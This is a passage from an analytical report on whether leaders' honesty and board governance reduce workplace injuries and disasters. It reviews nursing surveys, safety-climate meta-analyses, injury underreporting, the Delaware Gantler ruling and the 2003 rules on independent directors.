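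A case can also support a judgment about what would have happened if one decision had gone differently. At Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board determined that a flare would have prevented the explosion or made it much less severe. Engineers can work that out from the flow of liquid and vapor, but what people would have done with a warning can't be calculated and has to be judged from evidence such as NASA's record of postponing launches. Even if we were certain that Aldrich would have delayed Challenger, we still wouldn't know how often a better-informed board prevents a disaster.

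### A study that includes the safe companies

HSE suggested starting with well-governed organizations and reviewing their safety, or starting with safe ones and reviewing their governance. Studying only safe organizations would have the same flaw as studying only those that had disasters, so researchers need both kinds. They would not need to study all 1,000 organizations in the invented example. They could compare the 20 that had disasters with a sample of 60 similar ones that did not, as medical researchers compare patients who have a rare disease with a sample of similar healthy people. Researchers would expect about 18 of the 60 to have secretive executives if the true share among organizations without disasters was 30 percent, and about 42 if it was 70 percent. Chance would rarely produce a result that left them unsure which share was right.

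A study of this kind might proceed as follows:

1. Match each company that had a serious fire, explosion or toxic release with three that did not, in the same industry and with similar size, age of plant and debt. Counting accidents that killed nobody would provide many more cases.
2. Collect the internal hazard logs, safety audits and board papers from the three years before the accident, and from the same three years at the matched companies.
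3. Ask engineers who do not know which companies had accidents to pick out the hazards that deserved the board's attention, using only what people had recorded at the time.
4. Check whether the chief executive knew of each hazard, and whether the board papers described it clearly and early enough for directors to act.

Not telling the engineers which companies later had accidents would guard against hindsight bias. Finding out what the chief executive knew would show which warnings she withheld and which never reached her. If companies that later had accidents had withheld more warnings than the others, candor would be a useful predictor, although an unmeasured difference between the companies might still explain the result.

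*Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) took a similar approach at lower levels of an organization, matching surveys of employees at individual sites with company records of process safety incidents in the year before and the year after. Employees' views of routine housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both years. The link with earlier incidents calls for caution, because an accident can change how people describe their workplace. Board papers written before an accident are not affected by it in this way.

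Getting those papers would be the hardest part. HSE suspects that boards avoid such research because bad findings could damage their reputation or attract regulators. The companies that volunteered might also be unusually candid, which would bias the sample. A regulator that could demand the records from every company could avoid this, provided it asked for documents written before the study was planned.

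The hazard logs could mislead researchers as well. If engineers are afraid to write problems down, a company might log only two serious hazards in three years, report both to its directors and appear perfectly candid. To catch this, researchers would have to send their own inspectors to some plants and compare the inspectors' findings with the logs.

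## Leaders' honesty with their staff and injury rates

Unlike accident inquiries, staff surveys can include safe workplaces, and researchers can run them before anyone gets hurt. They can then check whether people who trust what their boss says about safety go on to have fewer injuries. These surveys test the first step in passing a warning from engineer to director, when someone who has seen a hazard decides whether to mention it. Most concern supervisors and minor injuries.

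### How a supervisor's word could prevent an injury

Suppose a head nurse tells her staff that safety comes first, but on a busy night she praises a nurse who finished early by skipping a step when disposing of used needles. The other nurses will probably learn more from the praise than from what she said about safety.

Halbesleben, Leroy and colleagues (2013), in *Living Up to Safety Values in Health Care*, proposed that leaders whose actions on safety match their words reduce injuries in two ways. First, this behavioral integrity makes rules credible. If the head nurse enforces the disposal procedure even when it slows the ward down, nurses conclude that she means it and follow the procedure. Second, it makes people readier to speak up. Nurses who have seen her keep her word can predict how she will take bad news, so they are more likely to feel psychological safety, the belief that one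 can report errors or disagree without being punished. If they tell her that a disposal bin is overfull, she can have it emptied before it hurts someone.

Credible rules can prevent injuries even if nobody tells the head nurse anything. But for candor, it matters most whether nurses speak up, because someone has to start passing bad news upward. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, found support for part of this account in surveys of 23 newborn intensive care units. Staff with more inclusive leaders felt safer speaking up, and those who felt safer took a more active part in improving care.

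Peker, Doğru and Meşe surveyed 389 production workers at a Turkish appliance factory for *Role of Supervisor Behavioral Integrity for Safety* (2022). Workers who thought top management cared about safety were more motivated to work safely and said they behaved more safely. This pattern was stronger among workers who thought their own supervisor's words and deeds matched. But the workers rated their own behavior and answered all the questions in one sitting, and the researchers did not compare the answers with injuries.

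### Three surveys of 658 nurses

Halbesleben and colleagues surveyed nurses at four hospitals in the American Midwest three times, six months apart, and asked about injuries. The hospitals employed 1,087 nurses outside management, and the final sample was the 658 who answered every survey and kept the same unit and head nurse throughout.

Nurses rated statements such as "Regarding safety, my head nurse delivers the consequences he or she describes." They also said whether they were afraid to express opinions to their supervisor and whether they bypassed safety procedures to save time. On a checklist, they marked the injuries they had had in the previous six months, such as needlesticks and chemical splashes. For each injury, they said how many days of work they had missed and whether they had reported it to the hospital. This let the researchers distinguish nurses who were rarely hurt from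 those who were hurt but didn't report it.

The results fit the theory. Nurses who rated their head nurse's integrity highly tended to feel safer speaking up and to take fewer shortcuts six months later. Nurses who felt safer speaking up and took fewer shortcuts tended to have fewer and less severe injuries six months after that, and to report a larger share of them. The coefficients linking psychological safety and rule-following to later injuries ranged from −0.21 to −0.66 for the number of injuries and from −0.12 to −0.50 for their severity, where zero means no relationship. The full model accounted for 43 percent of the variation in injuries in the last survey, compared with 27 percent for a model based on each measure's own past values.

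The direct link between leaders' integrity and injuries was much weaker. A head nurse's integrity in the first survey correlated at −0.19 with her nurses' injuries in the third, which corresponds to about 4 percent of the variation in injuries.

An injury might also lower a nurse's opinion of the head nurse. Halbesleben and colleagues tested a model in which injuries came first and attitudes followed, and it fit the data badly. That result is doubtful because of how they built the model. They added paths to a simpler one, which should not normally worsen the fit, yet the standard measure of misfit rose from 152 to 263. The plain correlations are also nearly the same in both directions over the full year. First-survey injuries had a correlation of −0.21 with third-survey ratings of the head nurse's integrity, and first-survey ratings had a correlation of −0.19 with third-survey injuries. Over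 the first six months, integrity was clearly the better predictor (−0.38 compared with −0.15), but over the next six it was marginally the worse one (−0.17 compared with −0.20). Injuries and ratings may well influence each other.

The reliance on self-reports is another weakness. A gloomy nurse might rate her boss poorly and also remember more injuries. The researchers compared the answers with the hospitals' records and found broadly similar injury rates, though the recorded rates were somewhat lower. At one hospital, nurses recalled an average of 1.98 injuries in six months, while the records showed 1.33. Because the surveys were anonymous, nobody could match individual nurses to their records.

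The researchers also could not tell which nurses shared a head nurse. The hospitals, all part of one health system, had only about 50 head nurses, so the study's 658 participants shared a small number of leaders. Nurses on one ward also share patients and equipment. Violent patients and too few staff on a ward could cause both injuries and resentment of the head nurse, however honest she was.

The researchers also measured safety-specific integrity, which mixes honesty with concern for safety. Adding nurses' ratings of the head nurse's general integrity to the analysis made no meaningful difference. Keeping promises about needles may matter because of what nurses learn from it about needles rather than about the head nurse's character.

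### Chief executives and the managers beneath them

The same question about character applies to research on chief executives. *Safety in the c-suite* (Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr, 2016) used answers from 2,714 front-line employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers at 54 organizations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Senior managers rated the chief executive, supervisors rated senior managers, and employees rated their supervisors and reported their own injuries. Because different people rated each level, one person's gloomy outlook could not distort the answers at every level.

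Chief executives' priorities and example appeared to reach the front line one layer at a time. Ethical chief executives seemed more committed to safety. Where they were committed, supervisors saw more commitment among senior managers, and employees saw more among supervisors. Employees whose supervisors supported safety had fewer injuries. The researchers did not test whether bad news traveled up the organization. They also collected the answers at a single point in time, so they could not show which of these came first.

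*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016), a report for the provincial safety program, gives simpler figures from overlapping groups of organizations. Across 65 of them, the correlation between a chief executive's ethical leadership and injuries that made employees miss work was −0.04, or practically nothing. The correlation for commitment to safety was −0.33. In a group of at most 31 organizations that took part two years running, first-year ratings had similar correlations with second-year injuries, −0.03 for ethical leadership and −0.35 for commitment to safety. With so few organizations, the −0.35 is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

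Tucker measured ethics by asking senior managers whether the chief executive made fair decisions, discussed business ethics and set a good example, but he did not ask whether the chief executive told them the truth. He measured commitment to safety by asking about specific actions, such as insisting on safety audits, giving safety staff the power they needed and listening to workers' ideas. A board choosing a chief executive would apparently learn more about future injuries from how candidates had handled audits than from their reputation for decency. The 54-organization study suggests that ethical leadership may still help indirectly, by making a chief executive more committed to safety.

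The researchers also found that including safety in senior managers' performance reviews could partly substitute for having an ethical chief executive. Managers reviewed this way strongly supported safety even under a chief executive with low ethical ratings. In the two-year group, such reviews were associated with fewer lost-time injuries a year later (a correlation of −0.42). Directors can ask for these reviews without first judging anyone's character.

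The organizations volunteered to take part, and 70 percent of the chief executives who answered in the second round led organizations that had already pledged to take safety seriously by signing a provincial charter. Tucker's team mailed about 1,000 invitations to organizations outside the charter, and only 1 percent responded. Leaders who did not care about safety probably stayed away, which could make the relationship look weaker than it is. Few of the organizations were especially hazardous. Of the 55 in the second round, 19 were government or municipal bodies and three were in mineral resources.

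### When injuries change opinions

The main objection to this research is that injuries can shape what employees think of their leaders. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) tested this in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It examined safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how highly their workplace ranks safety against output. Some of the pooled studies compared safety climate with later injuries, and others with injuries that had already happened. The table compares the results for work groups and sites with those of an earlier meta-analysis by Clarke, which combined group and individual ratings.

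| What employees rated | Correlation with later injuries | Correlation with earlier injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Safety climate, groups and individuals (Clarke, 2006) | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Safety climate, groups only (2010) | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Management's commitment to safety, groups only (2010) | −0.30 | −0.22 |

Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted safety climate slightly better than safety climate predicted injuries, but they called the difference very small. Each estimate is based on 10 or 11 results, and the margins of error overlap almost completely. Management's commitment to safety, the part of safety climate closest to leaders' conduct, predicted injuries better than injuries predicted it. It was among the best predictors of later injuries, and the only one whose relationship with them was reliably in the same direction across the pooled studies.

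Their finding is a bigger problem for studies that compare today's opinions with last year's injuries and attribute the difference to good leadership. For individual employees, Beus and colleagues found 32 results based on past injuries and only one study that tracked later injuries. Researchers still run one-time surveys. *Association between safety climate, safety participation, safety compliance, and occupational injuries*, a study of construction workers in Ethiopia, acknowledges that it cannot tell whether a poor climate led to injuries or injuries led to a poor opinion of the climate. The survey also missed anyone who was off work because of an injury.

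A safety climate survey's ability to predict later incidents can fade quickly. In *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014) matched survey answers from 7,467 employees at 42 sites of a chemical company with more than 14,000 incident records from the two years before and after. The incidents included injuries, fires, spills and damaged equipment. For the more serious incidents they could study, such as broken bones or damage of $10,000 to $150,000, safety climate explained about 11 percent of the differences between sites in the month after the survey. It explained 5 percent when they counted three months of incidents and only 1 percent when they counted five. For minor incidents, the figure mostly stayed between 3 and 6 percent for two years.

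With 42 sites and few serious incidents in any one month, chance could account for much of the 11 percent. Bergman and colleagues nevertheless recommended surveying staff at least every quarter. If they are right, a board that reads one safety survey a year is relying on outdated information for most of the year. Of the factors the researchers considered before safety climate, the danger of a site's chemical processes was generally the best predictor of its incidents.

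In *The association between safety climate and noncombat injury events* (2023), Socias-Morales, Haas and colleagues compared surveys from 1,547 US Air Force squadrons with each squadron's injury records. Squadrons that scored one point higher on a five-point scale of leadership and communication had a 60 percent lower injury rate. A one-point difference between squadron averages is large. The researchers adjusted for squadron size, but they pooled five years of surveys and injuries, so some of the injuries happened before the surveys.

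The results are mild evidence against the idea that scarce resources explain both poor leadership scores and injuries. If they did, one would expect a stronger link between resources and injuries. Each additional point in squadrons' ratings of their staff, time and equipment was associated with an injury rate only 13 percent lower, and chance could explain that difference. The evidence is mild because airmen's opinions of their resources are only a rough guide to the pressure on a squadron.

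*A Meta-Analysis of Leadership and Workplace Safety* (Lyubykh, Turner and colleagues, 2022), the largest recent meta-analysis, combined 194 samples totaling 104,364 people, but honesty was not one of the five kinds of leadership it covered. Task-oriented leadership contributed most to safety overall. Leadership that inspires change, which researchers had studied most, was not the largest contributor to any safety measure. *When safety is at stake, clarity and context seem to matter more* (Haskayne School of Business, 2022) links task-oriented leadership to clarity about what employees should do, and reports that passive leaders, who wait for mistakes before acting, made injuries more likely. The researchers also found signs of publication bias, in which studies with weak results go unpublished, and of inflated relationships where the same people reported on both leadership and safety. These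 problems suggest caution about the whole field.

Experiments could separate cause from effect, but there have been very few. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found one randomized trial aimed at safety climate, by the psychologist Dov Zohar, and no studies of attempts to change safety culture. Zohar tried to change how supervisors managed their subordinates, so even a clear success would show that better supervision helps, without showing that honesty does. To test honesty, researchers would need to make some leaders more candid and leave others as they were, perhaps by training a random half of a company's managers to share unwelcome facts with their staff.

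### The reporting paradox

A leader who encourages people to admit mistakes will hear about more of them, so an honest workplace can look dangerous in its error records. In *Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues (2012) found this in 54 nursing teams, each with a head nurse and at least three nurses who reported to her. According to Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk*, the nurses returned their surveys in sealed boxes or envelopes, and the researchers examined treatment errors six months later.

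Teams that gave safety a high priority reported fewer treatment errors to their head nurses, while teams that felt safe speaking up reported more. Head nurses whose words matched their deeds had teams with more of both qualities, so their integrity lowered the number of reported errors through the first and raised it through the second. The priority a team gave safety was more strongly related to its error count where nurses felt safer speaking up. That makes sense, because error counts better reflect how carefully a team works when people are willing to report errors.

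Peker and colleagues note an overall negative correlation between head nurses' integrity and reported errors, which they take to mean that nurses made fewer errors under head nurses with more integrity. They may be right, but the count includes only errors that nurses chose to report, so it cannot prove this.

The number of recorded injuries equals the number that happened multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose one hospital has 100 needlesticks and its frightened nurses report half of them, while another has 80 and its nurses report 90 percent. The first hospital would record 50 and the second 72, so the second would appear to have 44 percent more needlesticks when it actually had 20 percent fewer.

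When the share of injuries that staff report rises from *p* to *q*, the recorded number falls only if actual injuries fall by more than 1 − *p*/*q*. In the Halbesleben surveys, nurses reported an average of 60 to 71 percent of their injuries. If a more candid head nurse raised that from 60 to 90 percent, she would have to prevent more than a third of injuries for her ward's recorded number to fall. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that employees may leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of bonuses. At a workplace where two-thirds went unreported, full reporting would triple the recorded count even if the work became no more dangerous.

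Boards can make underreporting worse by rewarding low injury counts. In Tucker's survey, chief executives most often judged their senior managers' safety performance by measures such as injuries, near misses and compensation costs, along with the managers' own safety behavior. Managers whose reviews depend on a low count can lower it by preventing injuries or by discouraging people from reporting them, and the second is usually easier. If reports rise after a new manager arrives, then before blaming the manager, directors should find out whether people are getting hurt more often or have become less afraid to report injuries.

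Openness is not always the main influence on how many incidents are reported. At the chemical company, employees could choose whether to file a "learning event," a report on something others might learn from. If openness had mattered most, sites with a better safety climate should have filed more of these reports. Bergman and colleagues found that sites with more reports before the survey had a worse climate, presumably because more was going wrong there. In the Air Force, squadrons whose members said they reported every adverse incident and rarely broke procedures had fewer recorded injuries. However, Socias-Morales and colleagues counted recorded injuries, and people in a squadron that hides its injuries may still believe it reports everything.

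Despite the paradox, researchers can't treat every high count as a sign of honesty, since that would make the theory impossible to disprove. They should instead ask about injuries and reports separately, as Halbesleben and colleagues did, or count harm that is difficult to hide, such as deaths. The choice of measure can affect the results. Across the 65 organizations Tucker studied, chief executives' commitment to safety was clearly related to injuries that made people miss work, but only weakly related to his broader index of injuries.

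### From needlesticks to explosions

The nurses' injuries mostly concerned occupational safety. They are a poor basis for conclusions about process safety, since Texas City had a low injury rate before its explosion. The chemical company's data come closest to covering both kinds of safety, because its records included fires and releases. But Bergman and colleagues had to leave out the most serious category (deaths, permanent disabilities and damage above $150,000) because there were too few cases in four years.

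Some of what protects nurses should also protect a refinery. An inspector who finds a cracked tank, like a nurse after a medication error, needs to believe that her manager will not punish her for reporting it. The inspector probably needs to believe this more strongly, because emptying a tank costs more than replacing a disposal bin. Credible rules about gloves and needles are less likely to help a refinery, because workers can follow every rule they are given while a pipe corrodes out of sight.

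Studies of nuclear power are more relevant to rare disasters. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) studied American nuclear plants in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. *Nuclear industry safety culture* (Miller, Hammond and colleagues, 2019) cites their study as part of the evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. Meltdowns are so rare that researchers have to compare plants by their lesser problems and assume that plants with fewer of these problems are also less likely to have a catastrophe.

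Testing directly whether leaders' candor predicts catastrophes would take an enormous study. Suppose plants with candid leaders have a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and plants with evasive leaders have twice that. Researchers who followed 1,000 plants of each kind for five years would expect about five disasters in the first group and ten in the second. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so they couldn't be confident that the risks really differed.

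A chief executive's candor with directors also differs from a head nurse's honesty with nurses. The nurses judged how their boss treated people below her, whereas a chief executive answers to the directors and may fear them. If these studies are right, a chief executive who is honest with her engineers is more likely to hear about a cracked tank, but the studies contain no evidence about whether she will then tell the directors.

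## Company-wide evidence on disclosure, independent boards and injuries

No study of company injury data measures candor with a board directly, because researchers can rarely see what a chief executive knew or what the board heard. Instead, they check whether injuries rise or fall with a stand-in, such as how often a company corrects its published accounts, a change in executives' legal duties, or the number of outsiders on the board.

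Most of the injury figures come from yearly counts that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected from individual factories, warehouses and other workplaces until 2011. Researchers match these workplaces to the companies that own them, so they can compare thousands of sites, including the many that had no disaster. The drawback is that many teams have searched the same figures. If 20 teams each test a company trait that has nothing to do with safety, on average one will find a "significant" link by chance.

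The figures also mostly concern occupational safety. NACD, an association of American corporate directors, points out that the usual injury measures were low before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, even though the risk to workers was extremely high.

Older research on boards provides even less evidence. Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021), in *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, reviewed what researchers and advisers had written up to May 2017. They had hoped to learn how a board's behavior affects workers and what distinguishes the boards of companies with healthy employees, but they dropped both aims because none of their sources addressed them. Of the 49 sources they kept, 28 contained data, 16 only gave advice, and five gave advice that went far beyond their data. None tested a causal mechanism. One Canadian study in the review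 found that 90 percent of the people on boards' safety committees were convinced the committees strongly improved safety, but it found no conclusive evidence that they did. The 2013 review of hospital boards that HSE examined left much the same gap in the evidence.

### Accurate accounts and fewer injuries

In *Information quality and workplace safety* (2022), Hope, Wang and colleagues asked whether companies whose managers have better information also have fewer injuries. Outsiders can't see managers' information, so the researchers inferred its quality from what the company published. According to Risk & Insurance's *An Unexpected Approach to Worker Safety* (2023), they counted the information as good if the company forecast its earnings accurately, announced its results soon after the year ended, had no weaknesses in its internal controls and did not have to restate its accounts. They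 also checked whether the company had adopted software that gathers figures from all its departments into one system.

Workplaces owned by companies with better information had fewer injuries. For two measures of information quality, the injury rate was 3.3 and 4.3 percent lower. At a factory with 40 injuries a year, that would mean one or two fewer. CPA Practice Advisor's *More Rigorous Accounting Leads to Fewer Workplace Injuries, Study Finds* (2022) reports a sample of 1,300 companies and injury data from 2002 to 2011.

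A well-run company might be good at both accounting and safety. To deal with this, Hope and colleagues used statistical controls that remove lasting differences from the comparison. They also used two outside shocks that plausibly changed companies' information for reasons unrelated to safety, and the link remained. It was stronger at companies where headquarters made more of the decisions. That fits the idea that information matters, because distant executives depend on reports to learn about hazards that a plant manager can see, such as a wet floor. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if good management were the whole explanation.

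Danye Wang, one of the researchers, believes good accounts help by showing managers what injuries cost. Risk & Insurance cites surveys in which nearly half of senior finance executives thought lost work time had a critical effect on their company's results, but more than 70 percent did not know how much it cost them. Alcoa, the aluminum producer, is an exception that supports Wang's explanation. CPA Practice Advisor lists it among the companies that built their own tools, separate from the accounting system, for reducing injuries, so the quality of its accounts would reveal little about what its managers knew about safety.

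On this account, good information solves the problem of structural secrecy. Nobody at headquarters had added up the cost of injuries, so nobody there was hiding it. The study therefore provides evidence on whether executives hear of a danger, but hardly any on whether they then tell the directors. A chief executive could forecast earnings accurately every quarter without ever telling her board about a cracked tank.

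Hope and colleagues also found a weaker link at companies that were short of money, where information is less useful because the company may not be able to pay for repairs.

### Delaware makes officers answerable

A better study of candor would use an event that gave some executives, but not others, a new reason to speak up. The Delaware Supreme Court's January 2009 decision in *Gantler v. Stephens* came close to being such an event.

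The case concerned First Niles Financial, which had received three bids to buy the company around early 2005. Its board asked management to give two of the bidders the information they needed to examine it. William Stephens, the chairman and chief executive, and Lawrence Safarek, the treasurer, agreed. But they sent nothing to one bidder until it withdrew, and only then sent the information to the other. The board rejected the remaining offer without deliberating and later approved Stephens's own plan. Gantler, a shareholder and former director, sued.

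Safarek was an officer but not a director. Courts had long held that directors owe a company and its shareholders loyalty and reasonable care, but it had been unclear whether officers who are not directors owe the same duties. The Supreme Court held that they do, and it revived the claim that Safarek had breached them by failing to give the bidder full and timely information.

The ruling gave shareholders a clearer basis for suing officers over safety. After an explosion killed 29 men in a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued the directors and Jeffrey Jarosinski, the company's chief compliance officer, who was not on the board. They alleged that he had disregarded safety rules and failed to address poor conditions at the mine. Officers have reason to fear such a suit even if they win, because it can last for years and ruin their reputations.

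*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) tested whether the ruling made workplaces safer. It used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that injuries fall from 9 to 7 per 100 workers at the plants of companies under a new law, and from 8 to 7 at other companies' plants. Something besides the law was evidently making every plant safer, so researchers subtract the other companies' improvement: (7 − 9) − (7 − 8) = −1. They credit the law with preventing one injury per 100 workers, not two. The method works even if the plants under the law were more dangerous from the start, but it fails if they would have improved faster even without the law. Researchers usually check for this by seeing whether injury rates in the two groups moved in parallel before the law.

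Shen and colleagues matched workplaces owned by companies incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces in the same industry owned by companies incorporated elsewhere, and followed both groups from 2006 to 2011. A company's state of incorporation is a legal choice that has little to do with where it operates. For example, a Delaware company's factory in Ohio is subject to the same safety rules as a neighboring factory whose owner is incorporated in Ohio.

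After the ruling, the injury rate fell more at the Delaware companies' workplaces than at the matched workplaces. The difference was 0.64 injuries per 100 full-time workers, or about 8 percent of the average rate of 8.1. At a factory with 500 workers, this would mean three fewer injuries a year out of about 41. Severe injuries, meaning those that led to time off work, restricted duties or a job transfer, fell by 0.62, or about 11 percent of their average. Injury rates in the two groups had moved in parallel before 2009 and diverged about a year after the ruling.

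Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in severe injuries, which makes underreporting a less likely explanation. Employers supplied the figures, and frightened officers might have discouraged people from reporting injuries. If they had, minor injuries would probably have disappeared from the figures first, because they are easier to hide. If the ruling instead made employers record injuries more fully, the true improvement was larger than the figures show.

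The financial crisis is an obvious alternative explanation, because it struck just before the ruling. But Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between Delaware companies and the others in how profits, share returns or employment growth changed. They also used a separate set of ratings that flag companies for serious health and safety violations or controversies. Delaware companies had fewer flags for four years after the ruling, and the result held when the researchers left out 2008 to 2010.

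Shen and colleagues' most convincing test compared companies by whether the officers responsible for risk, compliance, legal affairs and finance sat on the board. An executive who was also a director already owed a director's duties, so the ruling should have changed little for that person. Injuries fell further at Delaware companies where none of these officers was a director, but did not change significantly where at least one was. A rival explanation would have to account for this difference as well as the one between Delaware and other states.

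Even so, the ruling affected only companies incorporated in Delaware, and it affected them all at the same time. The study covered thousands of workplaces but, in a sense, only one event. Any other change in about 2009 that affected Delaware companies, especially those with few executives on the board, could have produced the same figures.

### Why the Delaware evidence stops short of candor

The ruling also changed what executives disclosed. Levy, Shalev and Zur (2018), in *The Effect of CFO Personal Litigation Risk on Firms' Disclosure and Accounting*, studied chief financial officers (CFOs) who were not on their boards. After the ruling, these CFOs sounded more negative on calls with investors than either their chief executives or CFOs who were directors. Their companies also disclosed bad news earlier and kept their accounts more cautiously. The changes were larger at companies incorporated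 in Delaware.

Neither study measured what officers told their boards, so together they do not establish that fear of lawsuits reduced injuries by making officers more candid and alerting boards to dangers sooner. Shen and colleagues suggest something like this explanation. They observe that outside directors stay uninformed if managers choose not to report injuries, and they expected officers to report weaknesses to the board more fully and promptly after the ruling. Levy and colleagues studied what companies told investors, but a finance chief who warns investors about next quarter's sales has not necessarily told the directors anything about the machinery.

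The duty of care can also affect disclosure and injuries separately, because it gives an officer as much reason to remove a hazard as to disclose it. A compliance chief who fears a lawsuit may reduce injuries by ordering new machine guards without telling the board. The effects Shen and colleagues expected include this kind of effort, stricter enforcement of safety procedures and more spending.

Some of their other results could be explained by risk officers acting directly on hazards at least as well as by their candor with the board. Injuries fell further where the officer in charge of risk was powerful, which the researchers judged by comparing that officer's pay with the chief executive's. A weak officer needs the board's support to get a hazard fixed and a powerful one does not, so if reporting to directors were the main channel, one might have expected companies with weak officers to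 gain most. But a powerful officer may also find it easier to reach the directors. Injuries also fell further at companies that already had a formal system for managing risks across the whole business. Such a system can carry warnings upward, but it also gives officers procedures to enforce.

Finances again made a difference, with the improvement concentrated in companies that were not financially constrained. If officers at constrained companies also became more candid, their workers benefited little.

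Separating the explanations would require comparing board papers from before and after January 2009. If Delaware officers began to report more hazards, and injuries fell most at the companies where they did, candor would be a much more plausible explanation. If the papers stayed the same while injuries fell, the officers were probably acting on their own.

### The 2003 rules on independent directors

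Other researchers have studied the directors who receive the information. In 2003, after a series of accounting scandals, the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began requiring listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many companies already did, but the rest had to change their boards regardless of conditions in their factories. This allows another difference-in-differences comparison between the two groups.

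In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health*, the finance professors Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang report that requiring companies to switch to an independent board made workplaces safer. Injury and illness rates at these companies fell by 9 percent of the average, compared with companies that did not have to switch. The chance that a workplace would violate OSHA's safety standards fell by 17 percent of its average. The study covered 377 companies, 88 of which had to switch, and almost 35,000 yearly observations of workplaces between 1996 and 2008, according to Safety+Health's *Independence on corporate boards benefits worker safety, researchers say*.

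*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a paper from a January 2022 American Accounting Association meeting, reaches the opposite conclusion, that injuries rose at companies that moved to independent boards. It treats the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that led to the overhaul of boards, as the outside shock.

| | Guo and Wang | The 2022 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
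| Injuries after the move to an independent board | Fell by 9 percent of the average | Rose |
| Safety targets in executives' pay | Became more likely | Became less likely |
| Proposed reason | Outside directors care about their reputations and correct underspending on safety | Outside directors may want higher earnings now |

The disagreement about pay is more informative than the one about injuries. Injury counts are noisy, so two teams could find effects in opposite directions by chance. But researchers can look up whether a company ties its executives' pay to safety. If one team finds that such targets became more common and the other finds that they became rarer, the teams probably studied different companies or disagreed about which ones the rules had affected.

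It is debatable which companies the director independence rules affected. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, counted a company as affected only if it had to make at least two changes. Companies could also satisfy the rules without changing much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes companies that reclassified directors, and concludes that a chief executive can find ways to soften changes made against his wishes. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that companies replaced insiders with outside directors whose connections made them friendly. A director with social ties to the chief executive may therefore count as independent in the data and still not ask hard questions.

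Ownership could also matter. Guo and Wang found that the safety gains were concentrated in companies where long-term, employee-friendly investors held more shares than at the typical company. Shareholders elect directors, so directors with impatient shareholders may behave as the conference paper suggests. A sample with more impatient shareholders might then show injuries rising.

Guo and Wang's comparison also calls for caution, because before the rules the companies that had to change had nearly 4.4 more injuries and illnesses per 100 workers than the others. Kay and Vojtech note that such companies had chosen boards without an independent majority, and probably had characteristics that led them to do so. Suppose that their plants began at 14.4 injuries per 100 workers and the other plants at 10, and that safer machinery then cut the rate everywhere by 20 percent. The rate would fall by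 about 2.9 at the affected plants and by 2 at the others. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would attribute the extra 0.9 to the new directors, although they had done nothing. In a sample with Guo and Wang's mix of plants, that extra drop is about 8 percent of the average starting rate, close to the effect they found. These numbers are invented, and the example does not explain why the affected companies also spent more on safety relative to their sales.

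Neither study shows whether directors heard more bad news. Guo and Wang attribute the improvement to money and incentives, which a board can change without learning about any particular hazard, for example by doubling the inspection budget.

### Outsiders need information they can get cheaply

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) offers a possible reason why studies of independent boards disagree. It uses the same wave of rules to study financial performance, and finds that adding outside directors improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company but worsened it where information was hard to acquire.

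A 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* starts from a trade-off. Insiders know the business but may protect their own interests, while outsiders know less but have less reason to protect the chief executive. The harder it is for outsiders to become informed, the less valuable a board they control is compared with one that insiders control, and beyond some critical level of difficulty it is the worse of the two. A rule that forces every company to add outsiders will therefore help companies below that level and hurt those above it. In the draft, the gains and losses canceled out on average, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that outside directors do not matter.

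The same could happen with injuries. If outside directors make well-understood companies safer and opaque ones more dangerous, the overall result depends on how many of each a sample contains, and two careful studies could find opposite effects. Nobody seems to have tested this with injury data, but it would be a simple extension of existing work.

Candor matters here because executives largely determine how easily directors can get information. Directors can read an inspector's report if the chief executive shares it, but if she withholds it, they may need to hire their own engineer, and they would first have to suspect a problem. On this reasoning, independence and candor work together, and adding outsiders to the board of an evasive chief executive could leave it worse informed. This resembles Mitchell's argument that a chief executive's power grows as insiders leave the board.

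Duchin and colleagues used three measures of how hard it is for outsiders to get information about a company: how many stock analysts followed it, how closely those analysts agreed, and how accurately they predicted its earnings. They did not measure candor or hazards, so a company could rate as easy to understand even if nobody outside the plant knew that one of its tanks was cracked.

Directors also need enough standing to use what they learn. The University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes a study of 266 companies from 2002 to 2011 in which companies with more women on their boards had fewer accidents and injuries. The link was much stronger where the women held powerful positions on key committees. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, says this is because women in those positions feel more comfortable speaking up and get more support for their ideas. That interpretation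 is reasonable, but companies that give women powerful committee posts may differ from others in many other ways that affect safety.

### Pressure that produces both evasion and injuries

Even if poor disclosure and injuries are reliably linked, a third factor could cause both. The best evidence for such a factor comes from Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017), which compared companies that had just met or barely beaten stock analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably.

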